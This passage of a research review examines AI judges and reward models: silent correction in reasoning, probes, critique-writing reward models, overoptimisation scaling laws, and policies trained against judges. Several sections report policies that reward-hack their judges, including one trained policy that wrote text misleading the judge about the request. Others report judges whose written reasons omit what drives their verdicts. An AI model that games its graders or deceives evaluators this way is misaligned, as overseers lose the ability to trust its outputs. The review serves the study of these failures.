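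Three models based on DeepSeek-R1 often corrected mistakes silently. On school mathematics problems, they gave the right answer after uncorrected working in 55 to 78 per cent of cases and corrected the mistake openly in fewer than 6 per cent. Qwen3-4B corrected the mistake in its working in 42.7 per cent of cases and silently in 20.1 per cent. Silent corrections also occurred on newly written problems, and when the researchers hid the question and left the model only the faulty working. This suggests that memorising the answers or solving the problems again from scratch do not fully explain the silent corrections.

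Silent correction was much rarer when the models made their own mistakes. On the same school problems, the published figures imply that the four models reached a right answer from wrong working only 5 to 11 per cent of the time. A plausible reason is that a model can probably solve the problem when the error is inserted, but tends to make its own errors on problems it can't solve. The high rates for inserted errors are therefore better evidence of what written reasoning can omit than of how often it omits it in practice.

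Phan and colleagues then looked for the correction inside the models. They averaged the activations from final answers that followed corrupted working and subtracted the average from answers that followed sound working. They call the resulting direction the critique vector. The words most associated with it included "Wait" and "Nope". When a model was looking for mistakes in other solutions, adding the vector to its activations raised its success rate on flawed solutions by about 5 points on one benchmark, and subtracting the vector lowered it.

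The gain from adding the vector is evidence that the vector can causally influence judging, which a probe alone can't show. It doesn't prove that models rely on the vector when nobody adds it. Some of the gain may come from making the model generally more suspicious, since Qwen3-4B became slightly worse at accepting sound solutions. But overall performance still improved, so suspicion can't be the whole explanation.

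Silent correction can mislead a person who reads the working to decide whether to trust an answer. A person who finds "3 + 4 = 6" may reasonably reject the solution even though its final answer is correct. A judge's reasoned score could mislead in the same way if it reflected a correction that the written reasoning left out.

### A better number, still without a reason

These results somewhat strengthen the case for scores, because models can act on information that they don't put into words. But none of the studies compared a probe with a written critique that someone had checked, so they don't measure the CD gap. One result favours writing. When Villuri and colleagues let Qwen3-0.6B reason at length before answering, its accuracy rose from 50.0 to 90.2 per cent, which matched the probe without using any labels. A developer would benefit from that higher accuracy even if the extra text gave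 the model more computation instead of revealing what it had already worked out, as may have happened here.

How far a probe can be trusted depends on its labels. In mathematics, researchers can label each answer by comparing it with a known solution. Where people have to judge the answers themselves, the probe can learn their mistakes, much as a reporter in the SmartVault example could learn to predict what people believe. Gulati and Wunder note that a model's opinion of an answer usually agrees with the truth, so even a probe trained on correct labels may be reading the model's opinion. The opinion and the truth would differ when the model was confidently wrong, but the researchers didn't test such cases separately.

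A probe's output, like any other score, doesn't show the developer where the bug is. But the developer could use it to choose which programs get a written critique, and then test the critique's claims. This would save effort on programs that probably work, though a program whose bug the probe missed would never get a critique.

Probes have been tested as a source of training data only on fixed sets of answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram labelled pairs of answers from LLMBar twice, once with a judge's verdicts and once with a probe, then trained small models directly on those preferences. On 80 test pairs with human labels, the model trained on verdicts was right 46.3 per cent of the time, compared with 78.7 per cent for the one trained on the probe's labels and 82.5 per cent for one trained on human labels. On RewardBench 2, the gains were between 1 and 3 points. In both tests, the model in training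 could not search for new answers that the probe would overrate. Gulati and Wunder suggest using internal signals to supplement rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model could do so, but say that this would require independently verified outcomes and explicit tests for reward hacking.

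## Reward models that write a critique before they score

Since 2024, researchers have built reward models that write a critique of an answer, then score the answer based on both the answer and the critique. In most comparisons on fixed test sets, the critique makes the score more accurate. This is still a reasoned score, because nobody checks the critique. A developer who wants to show the critique to a person needs to know whether it improves the score through its content or only by giving the model more computation.

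### From critique to score

If x is the request, y the answer and z a critique, an ordinary reward model computes r(x, y). A critique-writing model first samples z and then computes r(x, y, z), reading its internal state at the end of the critique instead of at the end of the answer. It can also write m critiques of one answer and average the results:

score = [r(x, y, z₁) + … + r(x, y, zₘ)] / m

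Suppose a model's critiques find the bug in the session function 40 per cent of the time and make a false complaint about the correct version 10 per cent of the time. The model gives a reward of 0.2 after a critique with a complaint and 1.6 after one without. With one critique of each version, the model rates the correct version higher 36 per cent of the time, the buggy one higher 6 per cent of the time, and otherwise rates them equally. If a coin toss settles the ties, the model chooses correctly 65 per cent of the time. With 32 critiques of each version, the average rewards would be about 1.46 for the correct version and 1.04 for the buggy one, and the model would almost always choose correctly.

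Averaging removes only the errors that vary from one critique to the next. If more critiques faulted the correct version than identified the bug, averaging would make the model reliably wrong.

### Gains on test sets

The first results came in 2024. Ankner and colleagues trained "critique-out-loud" reward models, which learned from a stronger model's critiques. *Generative Verifiers* applied a similar idea to mathematics. Ye and colleagues gave a reward model critiques from a separate model and estimated that one preference pair with a good critique was as useful as about 40 pairs without one.

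A developer whose model is already the strongest has no better model to learn from. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, therefore trained a model on its own critiques. Their method, Critic-RM, has four steps:

1. Llama 3.1 70B writes ten critiques of each answer in a preference pair and gives the answer a mark from 1 to 10 with each critique.
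2. The program drops any pair in which the answer that people preferred doesn't have the higher average mark.
3. The model rates its own critiques, and the program keeps the best two for each answer. In a second version of the method, the model merges the ten critiques into summaries instead.
4. The model learns to write the critiques, then gradually shifts to predicting which answer people preferred.

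The last step minimises

λ × critique loss + (1 − λ) × preference loss

where λ stays at 1 for the first pass through the data and falls to 0.1 during the second. The researchers chose this order because a model learns more from practising varied critiques, but tends to overfit if it trains on the same preferences more than once.

Yu and colleagues report that Critic-RM improves accuracy by 3.7 to 7.3 per cent, but this range combines two comparisons. The 7.3 per cent figure comes from comparing Critic-RM with Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model used as a judge without Critic-RM's training. The fairer comparison is with a standard reward model trained on the same preference pairs. On RewardBench, a collection of paired answers, the standard model was right 86.4 per cent of the time, and the two versions of Critic-RM were right 89.6 and 90.5 per cent of the time. That is a gain of 3.2 to 4.1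 percentage points, or 3.7 to 4.7 per cent in relative terms.

Most of the gain came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 83.8 to about 94 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly. Critic-RM also did better than the standard model on three other benchmarks, and it beat the standard model on RewardBench when trained on only a tenth of the preference pairs. But Nemotron, a reward model with 340 billion parameters, scored 92.0 per cent without writing critiques, so a developer can also get accurate scores by using a larger model.

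Averaging over 32 critiques added only 0.9 points for one version of Critic-RM and 0.5 for the other. If its errors had varied between critiques as much as in the session example, averaging should have helped far more. Most of the remaining errors therefore probably recur across critiques.

Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the quality of the critiques. When they retrained a critique-out-loud model on the same pairs, it scored only 1.2 points higher than the standard model, and Critic-RM became less accurate without its filters. But the second step also removes pairs where the model's marks contradict the human label. Some of those labels are presumably wrong, and removing those pairs could help even a reward model that never writes a critique. A pair also passes the filter whenever the right answer gets higher marks, even if the critiques justify those marks badly.

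### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Wang and colleagues measured how often a judge picks the better answer for a bad reason. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained why they preferred one answer to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the main points from each judge's critique and from the human's, then compared them. Precision is the share of the judge's points that the person also made, and recall is the share of the person's points that the judge made. The two combine into

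F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and a critique counts as flawed if its F1 is 0.5 or less.

By this measure, 26 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, compared with 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter version of the judge RM-R1. In mathematics, where the researchers compared solutions with a reference, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

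This measure can count a critique as flawed even if everything it says is true. For example, if a person gives two reasons and the judge gives three, with one in common, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, which is too low to pass. The measure matched the researchers' own labels for 45 of 49 critiques, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

Lucky guesses alone would produce many of these cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the better answer in 82 per cent of HelpSteer3 pairs. It would reach that score if it identified the real difference in 64 per cent of pairs and guessed at random on the rest. It would then lack the right reason in 18 of every 82 correct verdicts, or 22 per cent, which is close to the measured 26 per cent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was right 80 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 24 per cent, well below the measured 34 per cent. Some of its critiques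 may have given good reasons that the human hadn't mentioned, or its verdicts may have rested on evidence it didn't write down, as the probe studies suggest can happen.

Bad reasons are also hard for another model to catch. When the researchers asked models whether a critique was correct, without showing them the human critique, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels on 73 per cent of the 49 critiques, GPT-5 mini on 49 per cent and GPT-4o mini on 27 per cent. GPT-4o mini's result is so far below chance that its mistakes must have been mostly in the same direction.

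### Training on human critiques

If a score depends on what the critique says, training a judge to write better critiques should also improve its verdicts. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving a judge a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right verdict, and 1 + λ if the verdict was right and the critique also matched the human one. Because human critiques are expensive, they trained a second model to predict whether a critique would match and used its predictions for pairs without a human critique. They kept updating this model during training because it became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed.

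Across seven benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained this way averaged 63.4 per cent, compared with 61.6 for one trained on verdicts alone. (The paper gives an average of 64.8 for the first judge, which doesn't match its seven results.) The first judge's critiques were also less formulaic. They used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 in the other judge's critiques, and had more words like "incorrect" and fewer like "comprehensive".

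A better test of the critiques' content is whether they help correct an answer. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro two draft answers and told it to write a new one using only changes that the critiques called for. It solved 87.2 per cent of the programming problems in HumanEval+ with the new judge's critiques and 82.3 per cent with the verdict-only judge's. On mathematics, the figures were 68.4 and 67.0 per cent. Gemini may have fixed some errors without the critiques' help, but it could do that in both conditions, so the difference probably reflects what the critiques said.

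The new judge also chose better programs. When it picked the best of eight answers to each HumanEval+ problem, its choices were correct 86.0 per cent of the time. The verdict-only judge's choices were correct 75.0 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 77.1 per cent for single answers.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) later got much less from the same method in *EnGRICH*. They trained two judges with it and compared them with judges trained on verdicts alone. Average accuracy across seven benchmarks, most of them the same as before, was 0.3 points higher for Qwen3-4B and 0.2 points lower for Gemma 3 12B. They argue that reducing a human critique to a single similarity score discards most of the detail.

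Their own method turns human critiques into lists of key points and trains a model to write such lists for other pairs. A second model then checks the judge's critique against the list. If the critique gets m points right, omits u and misstates e, its score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers two of four points and omits the others scores 4/6, or 0.67. If it misstates the other two instead, it scores 4/8, or 0.50. The judge receives this score as a bonus only when its verdict is right. If all its attempts at a pair reach the wrong verdict, they earn the same reward and the judge learns nothing from them. In that case, the judge is shown which points it missed and tries again, without being told the right answer.

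Compared with training on verdicts alone, this method raised average accuracy from 65.9 to 69.2 per cent for Qwen3-4B and from 67.4 to 70.3 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method from the Gemma judge one at a time. The first column below shows the average of its seven benchmark results. The second shows the share of correct verdicts whose critiques GPT-5.5 judged to have too little in common with the human ones.

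| Version of the method | Average accuracy | Right verdicts with unreliable critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3% | 17.1% |
| No second attempts | 69.3% | 19.9% |
| No key-point bonus | 68.2% | 25.8% |
| Key points used only for pairs with human critiques | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Key-point writer not updated during training | 66.7% | 23.0% |

Removing the bonus made both the critiques and the verdicts worse, which supports the idea that better reasons lead to better choices. But a judge's reasons can move closer to people's without its choices improving. The last two versions wrote more reliable critiques than the version without the bonus, yet chose the better answer less often. Training a model to imitate human critiques lowered Qwen's accuracy from 62.9 to 61.4 per cent but raised Gemma's from 63.1 to 65.2.

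How closely the critiques matched human ones also depends on the measure. On another measure, where full agreement would score 100, the key-point bonus raised the Gemma judge's score only from 15.0 to 19.4.

### Reasons that fit the verdict

A judge might also choose an answer first and then find reasons for it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, warn that judges often invent critiques to justify biased choices. They didn't measure how often this happens, but they did test a remedy in which the judge writes its criteria from the request alone and then checks each answer against them. Criteria written this way can't be tailored to an answer the judge already prefers.

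The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, many chosen because the worse answer is longer, tidier or more confident. Experts wrote criteria for each request without seeing the answers. The table shows how often judges picked the better answer.

| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
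| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Writing criteria before judging helped DeepSeek-V3.2 a lot, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro gained only about 3 points. Criteria written by humans added another 22 to 28 points for every judge in the table. For the stronger judges, then, poor criteria may be a bigger problem than reasons invented to fit a verdict. In one case, a user asked about the savings on 120,000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human criteria required asking for the rate. The model's criteria checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that used a made-up rate of 3 per cent.

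These experiments are the clearest evidence that the text's content matters, not just its amount. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 per cent when it sampled 32 sets of criteria instead of 4. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 75.4 to 85.3 per cent when it received eight human criteria instead of two. Bad criteria misled people too. On 100 pairs, human evaluators were right 92 per cent of the time with human criteria and 61 per cent with Gemini's.

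However, human criteria give the judge an expert's knowledge of what the request needs. Their success shows that the right written criteria can improve a verdict, but a judge may not be able to write them itself. RubricBench may also make judges' reasoning look worse than it usually is, because Zhang and colleagues selected some pairs on which judges had already reasoned badly.

A judge's verdict doesn't always follow from its reasons, even when the reasons are good. One judge given human criteria noted that an answer lacked the complete code they required, then chose that answer for its better explanation. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, counted similar cases in fact-checking. Judges read a claim with evidence and could label it supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. Of 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly labeled 44 as supported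 or refuted.

When Xu had the judge list the evidence for and against each claim before ruling, that number fell to 27, so writing the list did affect the verdicts. But in 18 of those 27 cases, the judge had listed evidence for the other side. The same was true of 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33 one-sided verdicts, and of 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 for two open-weight judges. Some of these verdicts may be defensible, since a judge can reasonably give little weight to evidence it has listed, and no independent reviewers confirmed that the claims deserved the label "conflicting".

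### Losing the graded score

Writing out its reasoning first can also make a judge's score less useful. Many judges use the probability of a verdict word as their score, as in the yes/no ratio of 0.83 for the session function. Xu looked at these probabilities for gpt-oss-120b, which reasoned in writing before giving a verdict on the fact-checking task. In 279 responses, the probability of the chosen verdict had a median of 1.000 and never fell below 0.99998. In the 57 responses where the judge wrongly took a side on a conflicting claim, "conflicting" wasn't among the twenty most likely next tokens.

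The judge wasn't certain from the start. By the time it reached the verdict, its reasoning had already stated a conclusion, and the verdict only repeated it. If v is the written reasoning, the judge's overall probability of calling an answer flawed is

P(flawed) = sum over all v of P(v) × P(flawed given v)

Suppose a judge's reasoning finds the session function flawed in 60 per cent of runs and sound in the other 40. The overall probability of a flaw is about 0.60, but any single run gives a score near 1 or near 0, depending on which reasoning the judge wrote. You therefore can't tell from one run how uncertain the judge is.

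If a model gives a score of almost exactly 1 to every program it judges flawed, a reviewer can no longer use the scores to decide which to read first. Similarly, best-of-N can't use the scores to choose among answers that tie for the highest.

Averaging over several runs, as *Generative Verifiers* does, restores some of the gradation. With 16 runs that each return nearly 0 or 1, the score can take only 17 values, and a true average of 0.60 would typically come out between 0.48 and 0.72. Sixteen runs also take 16 times as much compute as one. The average measures how consistently the judge reaches a verdict, so a wrong answer that the judge accepts every time still scores near 1.

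Asking judges to state their confidence may not help much either. In a panel of three older models that Xu tested, average confidence was 0.90 when the panel wrongly took a side on a claim with conflicting evidence and 0.93 when it correctly called a claim supported or refuted. The panel was 0.96 confident in rejecting the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, even though the evidence included a qualification about lung patients who wear N95 masks for long periods.

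The near-certain probabilities come from one model on one task, and a judge that reasoned more tentatively might give its final word a less extreme probability. Critic-RM avoids this problem because its score comes from a separate layer trained to compare answers, not from the probability of a word. But a single score still depends on which critique the model wrote.

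## Training against judges that answer directly and judges that reason first

Writing a critique first usually makes a judge more accurate on a fixed set of answers. Training is a harder test because the policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In experiments that tracked the results with a second, more trusted judge, judges that reasoned first had no consistent advantage. In the most detailed experiment, judges that reasoned first seemed far better at first, but no longer did once the researchers read the policy's outputs.

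### The overoptimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023; first released in 2022) set the pattern for this research. People are too slow and expensive to score every version of a policy, so the researchers used a fixed reward model, the gold-standard judge, instead. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on its preferences, then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold-standard score peaked and then fell.

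They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model. The gain in gold reward followed a different formula for each method:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25.

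| Answers sampled (N) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

Answer quality peaks at d = α/(2β). A developer who sampled a million answers would end up with a worse one than a developer who sampled four. The proxy's score for the chosen answer would rise with each row of the table, so the developer couldn't detect the decline from that score.

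For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, it peaks at a d of about 7.4 and falls back to its starting value at about 20. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-N for the same amount of optimisation, so the two methods' distances aren't comparable. Adding a penalty on KL divergence didn't change the gold reward at any given distance.

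Developers can also train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization still occurs in this case, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits it when GPT-4's judgements are used in place of a gold reward.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the gold rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution. The gain can't exceed

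σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of the gold rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. The formula contains two limits, and the lower one applies. A policy that must stay close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best answers, and a proxy trained on few comparisons can't identify them.

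The practical advice is to let K grow with the logarithm of M. For best-of-N, a developer with twice as many comparisons can therefore sample about twice as many answers. But the gain grows slowly with extra data. If it grew exactly as √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which chose from up to 8,192 answers. A curve based on √log M explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward. A curve based on log M fit nearly as well, and slightly better when the smallest proxy was trained on noisy labels, so the evidence for the logarithm is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

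The theory explains why further optimisation stops producing gains, but not why the gains reverse. According to the theory, a developer who made the best possible use of the comparisons could optimise harder without losing anything. The experiments used neither reinforcement learning nor judges that write out their reasoning, so they can't show whether written reasoning changes this pattern.

### Matched judges under reinforcement learning

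Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, made that comparison at Meta and Yale. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that reasons about an answer and then gives it a whole-number score from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its judgements to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family, in two kinds:

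- Direct judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give the score at once. They return a raw score.
- Reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. They return a reasoned score.

The reasoning judges then went through a round of reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 − (t − s)²/81, where s was the gold judge's score and t was the smaller judge's. Giving a 4 to an answer that the gold judge scored 7 earned 0.89, and an invalid score earned −1. This round mainly stopped the judges from producing garbled or endless output.

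Liu and colleagues used each judge's scores to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 held-out requests but never supplied the reward.

Training against the direct judges produced the same curve that Gao and colleagues had found. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested with that judge and one policy.

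With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, gold scores eventually fell, though less severely than with a direct judge of the same size.

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted these outcomes. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

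| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14B | 87.8 | Peaks, then falls |
| Direct, 14B, given the gold judge's criteria | 89.7 | Peaks, then falls |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Keeps rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, without the gold judge's reasoning to imitate | 86.0 | Peaks, then falls |

The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less often than either large direct judge did, but only the policies trained against the reasoning judge kept gaining gold reward.

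### What the policies had learned

Liu and colleagues then read 100 outputs from the Llama 3.1 8B policy they had trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy consistently failed to do what the user asked and instead wrote text that misled the judge about the request and about the quality of the output.

The gold judge's instructions already told it to check for outputs crafted to win a high score and to treat them as very poor. The researchers rewrote these instructions several times, eventually to target this specific pattern, but the gold judge still did not detect it.

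The deception also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. The policy, a small Llama model, scored 89.6 per cent against Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers. That was higher than Gemini 2.5's score and close to the 92.4 per cent scored by OpenAI's o3. The policy did less well on the benchmark's difficult technical questions, scoring 39.1 per cent against o3-mini. The other two policies didn't do as well on the benchmark.

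A further experiment used judges that compared two answers instead of scoring one. The policy trained with the reasoning judge scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on the technical questions, again by deceiving the judge. For the policies that the researchers inspected, the high scores came from learning to please judges, and much of that skill transferred to GPT-4.1. Since GPT-4.1 and the gold judge both come from OpenAI, the test doesn't show how well the skill would transfer to unrelated judges. The slow gains in the first several hundred steps may have been real improvements, but no human ratings are available to check this.

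A plausible explanation for the different curves is that the reasoning judges had learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so outputs that exploited those weaknesses got high scores from both. The direct judges had different weaknesses, which the policies learned to exploit first, and the gold judge gave those outputs low scores. Two results in the table fit this explanation. Reasoning judges that were not given the gold judge's reasoning led to the same collapse as direct judges, and so did a direct judge that was given the gold judge's criteria for each request but not its reasoning. If this explanation is right, the direct judges' failure was safer for a developer because the falling gold score made it visible.

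The results for longer reasoning are ambiguous in the same way. Liu and colleagues trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on shorter samples of the gold judge's reasoning. The version that wrote about 43 tokens (words or parts of words) per judgement had an agreement of 79.9, and the policies trained against it showed clear reward hacking. At about 200 tokens, agreement was 86.0 and the policies did better, especially one based on Qwen2.5. The full version, at about 980 tokens, produced the highest gold scores. Longer reasoning helped policies score higher with the gold judge, but perhaps by making the training judge a closer copy of it. The shortest version also learned from fewer examples (125,000 instead of about 164,000), which could explain part of its weakness.

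### A gold judge that doesn't reason

If resemblance to the gold judge matters this much, a gold judge that answers directly should favour direct judges. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used such a gold judge in an experiment on creative writing, reported in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. It was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict, without reasoning first, which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. It was right for 79 per cent of held-out pairs.

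Its verdicts were the training data for judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Answer-only judges learned to state the verdict immediately, while thinking judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained by reinforcement learning on whether their verdict was right. Each policy then wrote two new stories for a prompt, the judge chose one, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like the chosen one.

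The thinking judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size. In training, the order usually reversed. The answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons, by an average of 126 points across all eight. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of D points implies a win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

so 126 points means winning about 67 per cent of the time. The range of uncertainty excluded zero in five of the eight comparisons, and it doesn't cover the variation that repeated training runs would show.

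One run with a thinking judge, in which the judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters, clearly shows overoptimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. That fall means the gold judge would pick the earlier version about 85 per cent of the time. Training the judge for longer didn't necessarily help. A thinking judge that was 79.2 per cent accurate produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge that was 82.3 per cent accurate.

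These results don't establish that direct answers make better rewards. The two kinds of judge differed in how they learned as well as in whether they reasoned, and the gold judge was itself an answer-only model from the same family. When Raychev and colleagues used a different Qwen3 model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the answer-only side's story 42 times, about half. The gold judge's ratings are also open to doubt. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the answer-only side's best-rated policy began with the same line.

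The study conflicts with that of Liu and colleagues less than the two papers' main results suggest. Its reasoning judges were trained on verdicts alone and failed, as did the reasoning judges that Liu and colleagues trained that way. In each study, the successful judges were the ones that worked most like the gold judge, whether it reasoned first or answered directly. Comparisons with either gold judge therefore can't settle which kind of judge is harder to exploit.

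*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for judges that watch for reward hacking during training. Reasoning helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse, even though all the judges had performed similarly on a fixed test.

### The judge's ability or its distance from the policy

Mathematics avoids the problem of an unreliable gold judge, because researchers can check the answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used school mathematics problems to study what determines how quickly and thoroughly a policy exploits a judge. One possibility is the capability gap between judge and policy, in which case developers would have to keep improving their judges as their policies improved. The other is the judge's own ability, regardless of the policy.

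Wang trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against eight judges, in twelve combinations. The judges saw a problem and a solution but not the right answer, and gave a yes/no score without reasoning. No combination raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 percentage points at any stage, while the judges accepted more and more answers. In the worst case, a judge went from accepting 62 per cent of the smaller policy's answers to accepting all of them, as the policy's accuracy fell from 33 to 2 per cent. Researchers have seen a similar pattern in models that train on their own verdicts.

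The accepted answers were usually ordinary wrong solutions. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the policy worked out each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter judge scored it 0.82. A critique pointing to the last sum would have been easy to confirm with a calculator.

Wang also rewarded the policies for correct answers, to test whether they could improve. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so its failure to improve under the judges was due to the judges. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with these rewards, so the judges don't fully explain its lack of progress.

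A developer watching the training run could have missed the failure, because the accuracy of answers sampled during training rose in eleven of the twelve combinations. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the accuracy of the larger policy's randomly sampled answers rose by 23 points in 50 steps, but the accuracy of its single most likely answers rose by only 3.5 points, which was within the margin of error. The policy was mostly giving the answers it already favoured more often.

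To separate the two explanations, Wang compared combinations chosen in advance. The gap was logit(judge's AUROC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)) and AUROC again measures how well the judge ranks answers. The measure of damage was the fooled fraction,

(F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted before training and F is the share it accepts later. A judge that goes from accepting 26.5 per cent of wrong answers to accepting 86 per cent has a fooled fraction of about 0.81.

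| | 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 1.5B policy, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's AUROC at the start | 0.844 | 0.873 |
| Policy's accuracy at the start | 33% | 61% |
| Capability gap | 2.40 | 1.49 |
| Typical step at which the fooled fraction reached 0.5 | 26 | 90 |
| Fooled fraction late in training | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The 3-billion-parameter judge was further ahead of its policy than the larger judge was, yet its policy exploited it 3.5 times sooner and about twice as thoroughly. A second pair gave the same result, so the gap between judge and policy did not determine how soon the policy exploited the judge.

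Across all twelve combinations, judges with a higher AUROC had a lower fooled fraction late in training (a rank correlation of −0.69), while the correlation with the gap was weaker and could have been zero. But twelve combinations were too few to show that the two correlations really differed. A judge's size alone didn't keep it from being fooled. Against the small policy, the fooled fraction was 0.37 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, 0.67 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 0.85 for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge.

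Other evidence on the gap is mixed. Raychev and colleagues found that larger answer-only judges kept helping a 4-billion-parameter policy even at more than three times its size, which suggests that a judge's ability still matters beyond the point where it matches the policy's. With a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, however, an 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold rating at about step 130, versus step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter policy, as one would expect if a stronger policy finds a judge's weaknesses sooner.

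The most important case for overseeing advanced models is a judge much weaker than the policy, which Wang's experiment barely tests. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it could solve about as many of the problems as the policy could. The policy fooled this judge almost completely, but the same policy also fooled a larger judge almost completely.

### Reasoning that nobody checked

No person or independent verifier checked a judge's reasoning in any of these experiments before its score became a reward. The experiments therefore test scores given after reasoning, and they don't show that reasoning makes a score harder to exploit. The strongest result in favour of reasoning depends on a gold judge that the policy had learned to deceive.

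Checking the reasoning might have changed that result. Liu and colleagues print one of the gold judge's written judgements, where it repeats a false claim from the policy's output, concludes that the output contains nothing adversarial and gives it a 9. Someone who compared this reasoning with the user's request could have seen that the claim was false. People couldn't have checked every judgement, since each training run involved more than a million outputs, but Liu and colleagues exposed the deception by reading roughly a hundred.

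## A model trained on its own verdicts: plausible answers in place of correct ones

In some training methods, a model grades its own answers and trains on the grades, so the developer needs neither human labels nor reference solutions. This assumes that the model's grades track correctness. Zhou (2026) tested this assumption in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* using school arithmetic, where a program can check every answer. Training raised the share of answers that the model accepted but not the share that were correct.

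### Grading its own arithmetic

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B and a set of word problems called GSM8K. Each round of training had three steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 problems.
2. The same model, with no reference solution, scores each answer from 0 to 1. It accepts an answer that scores at least 0.5.
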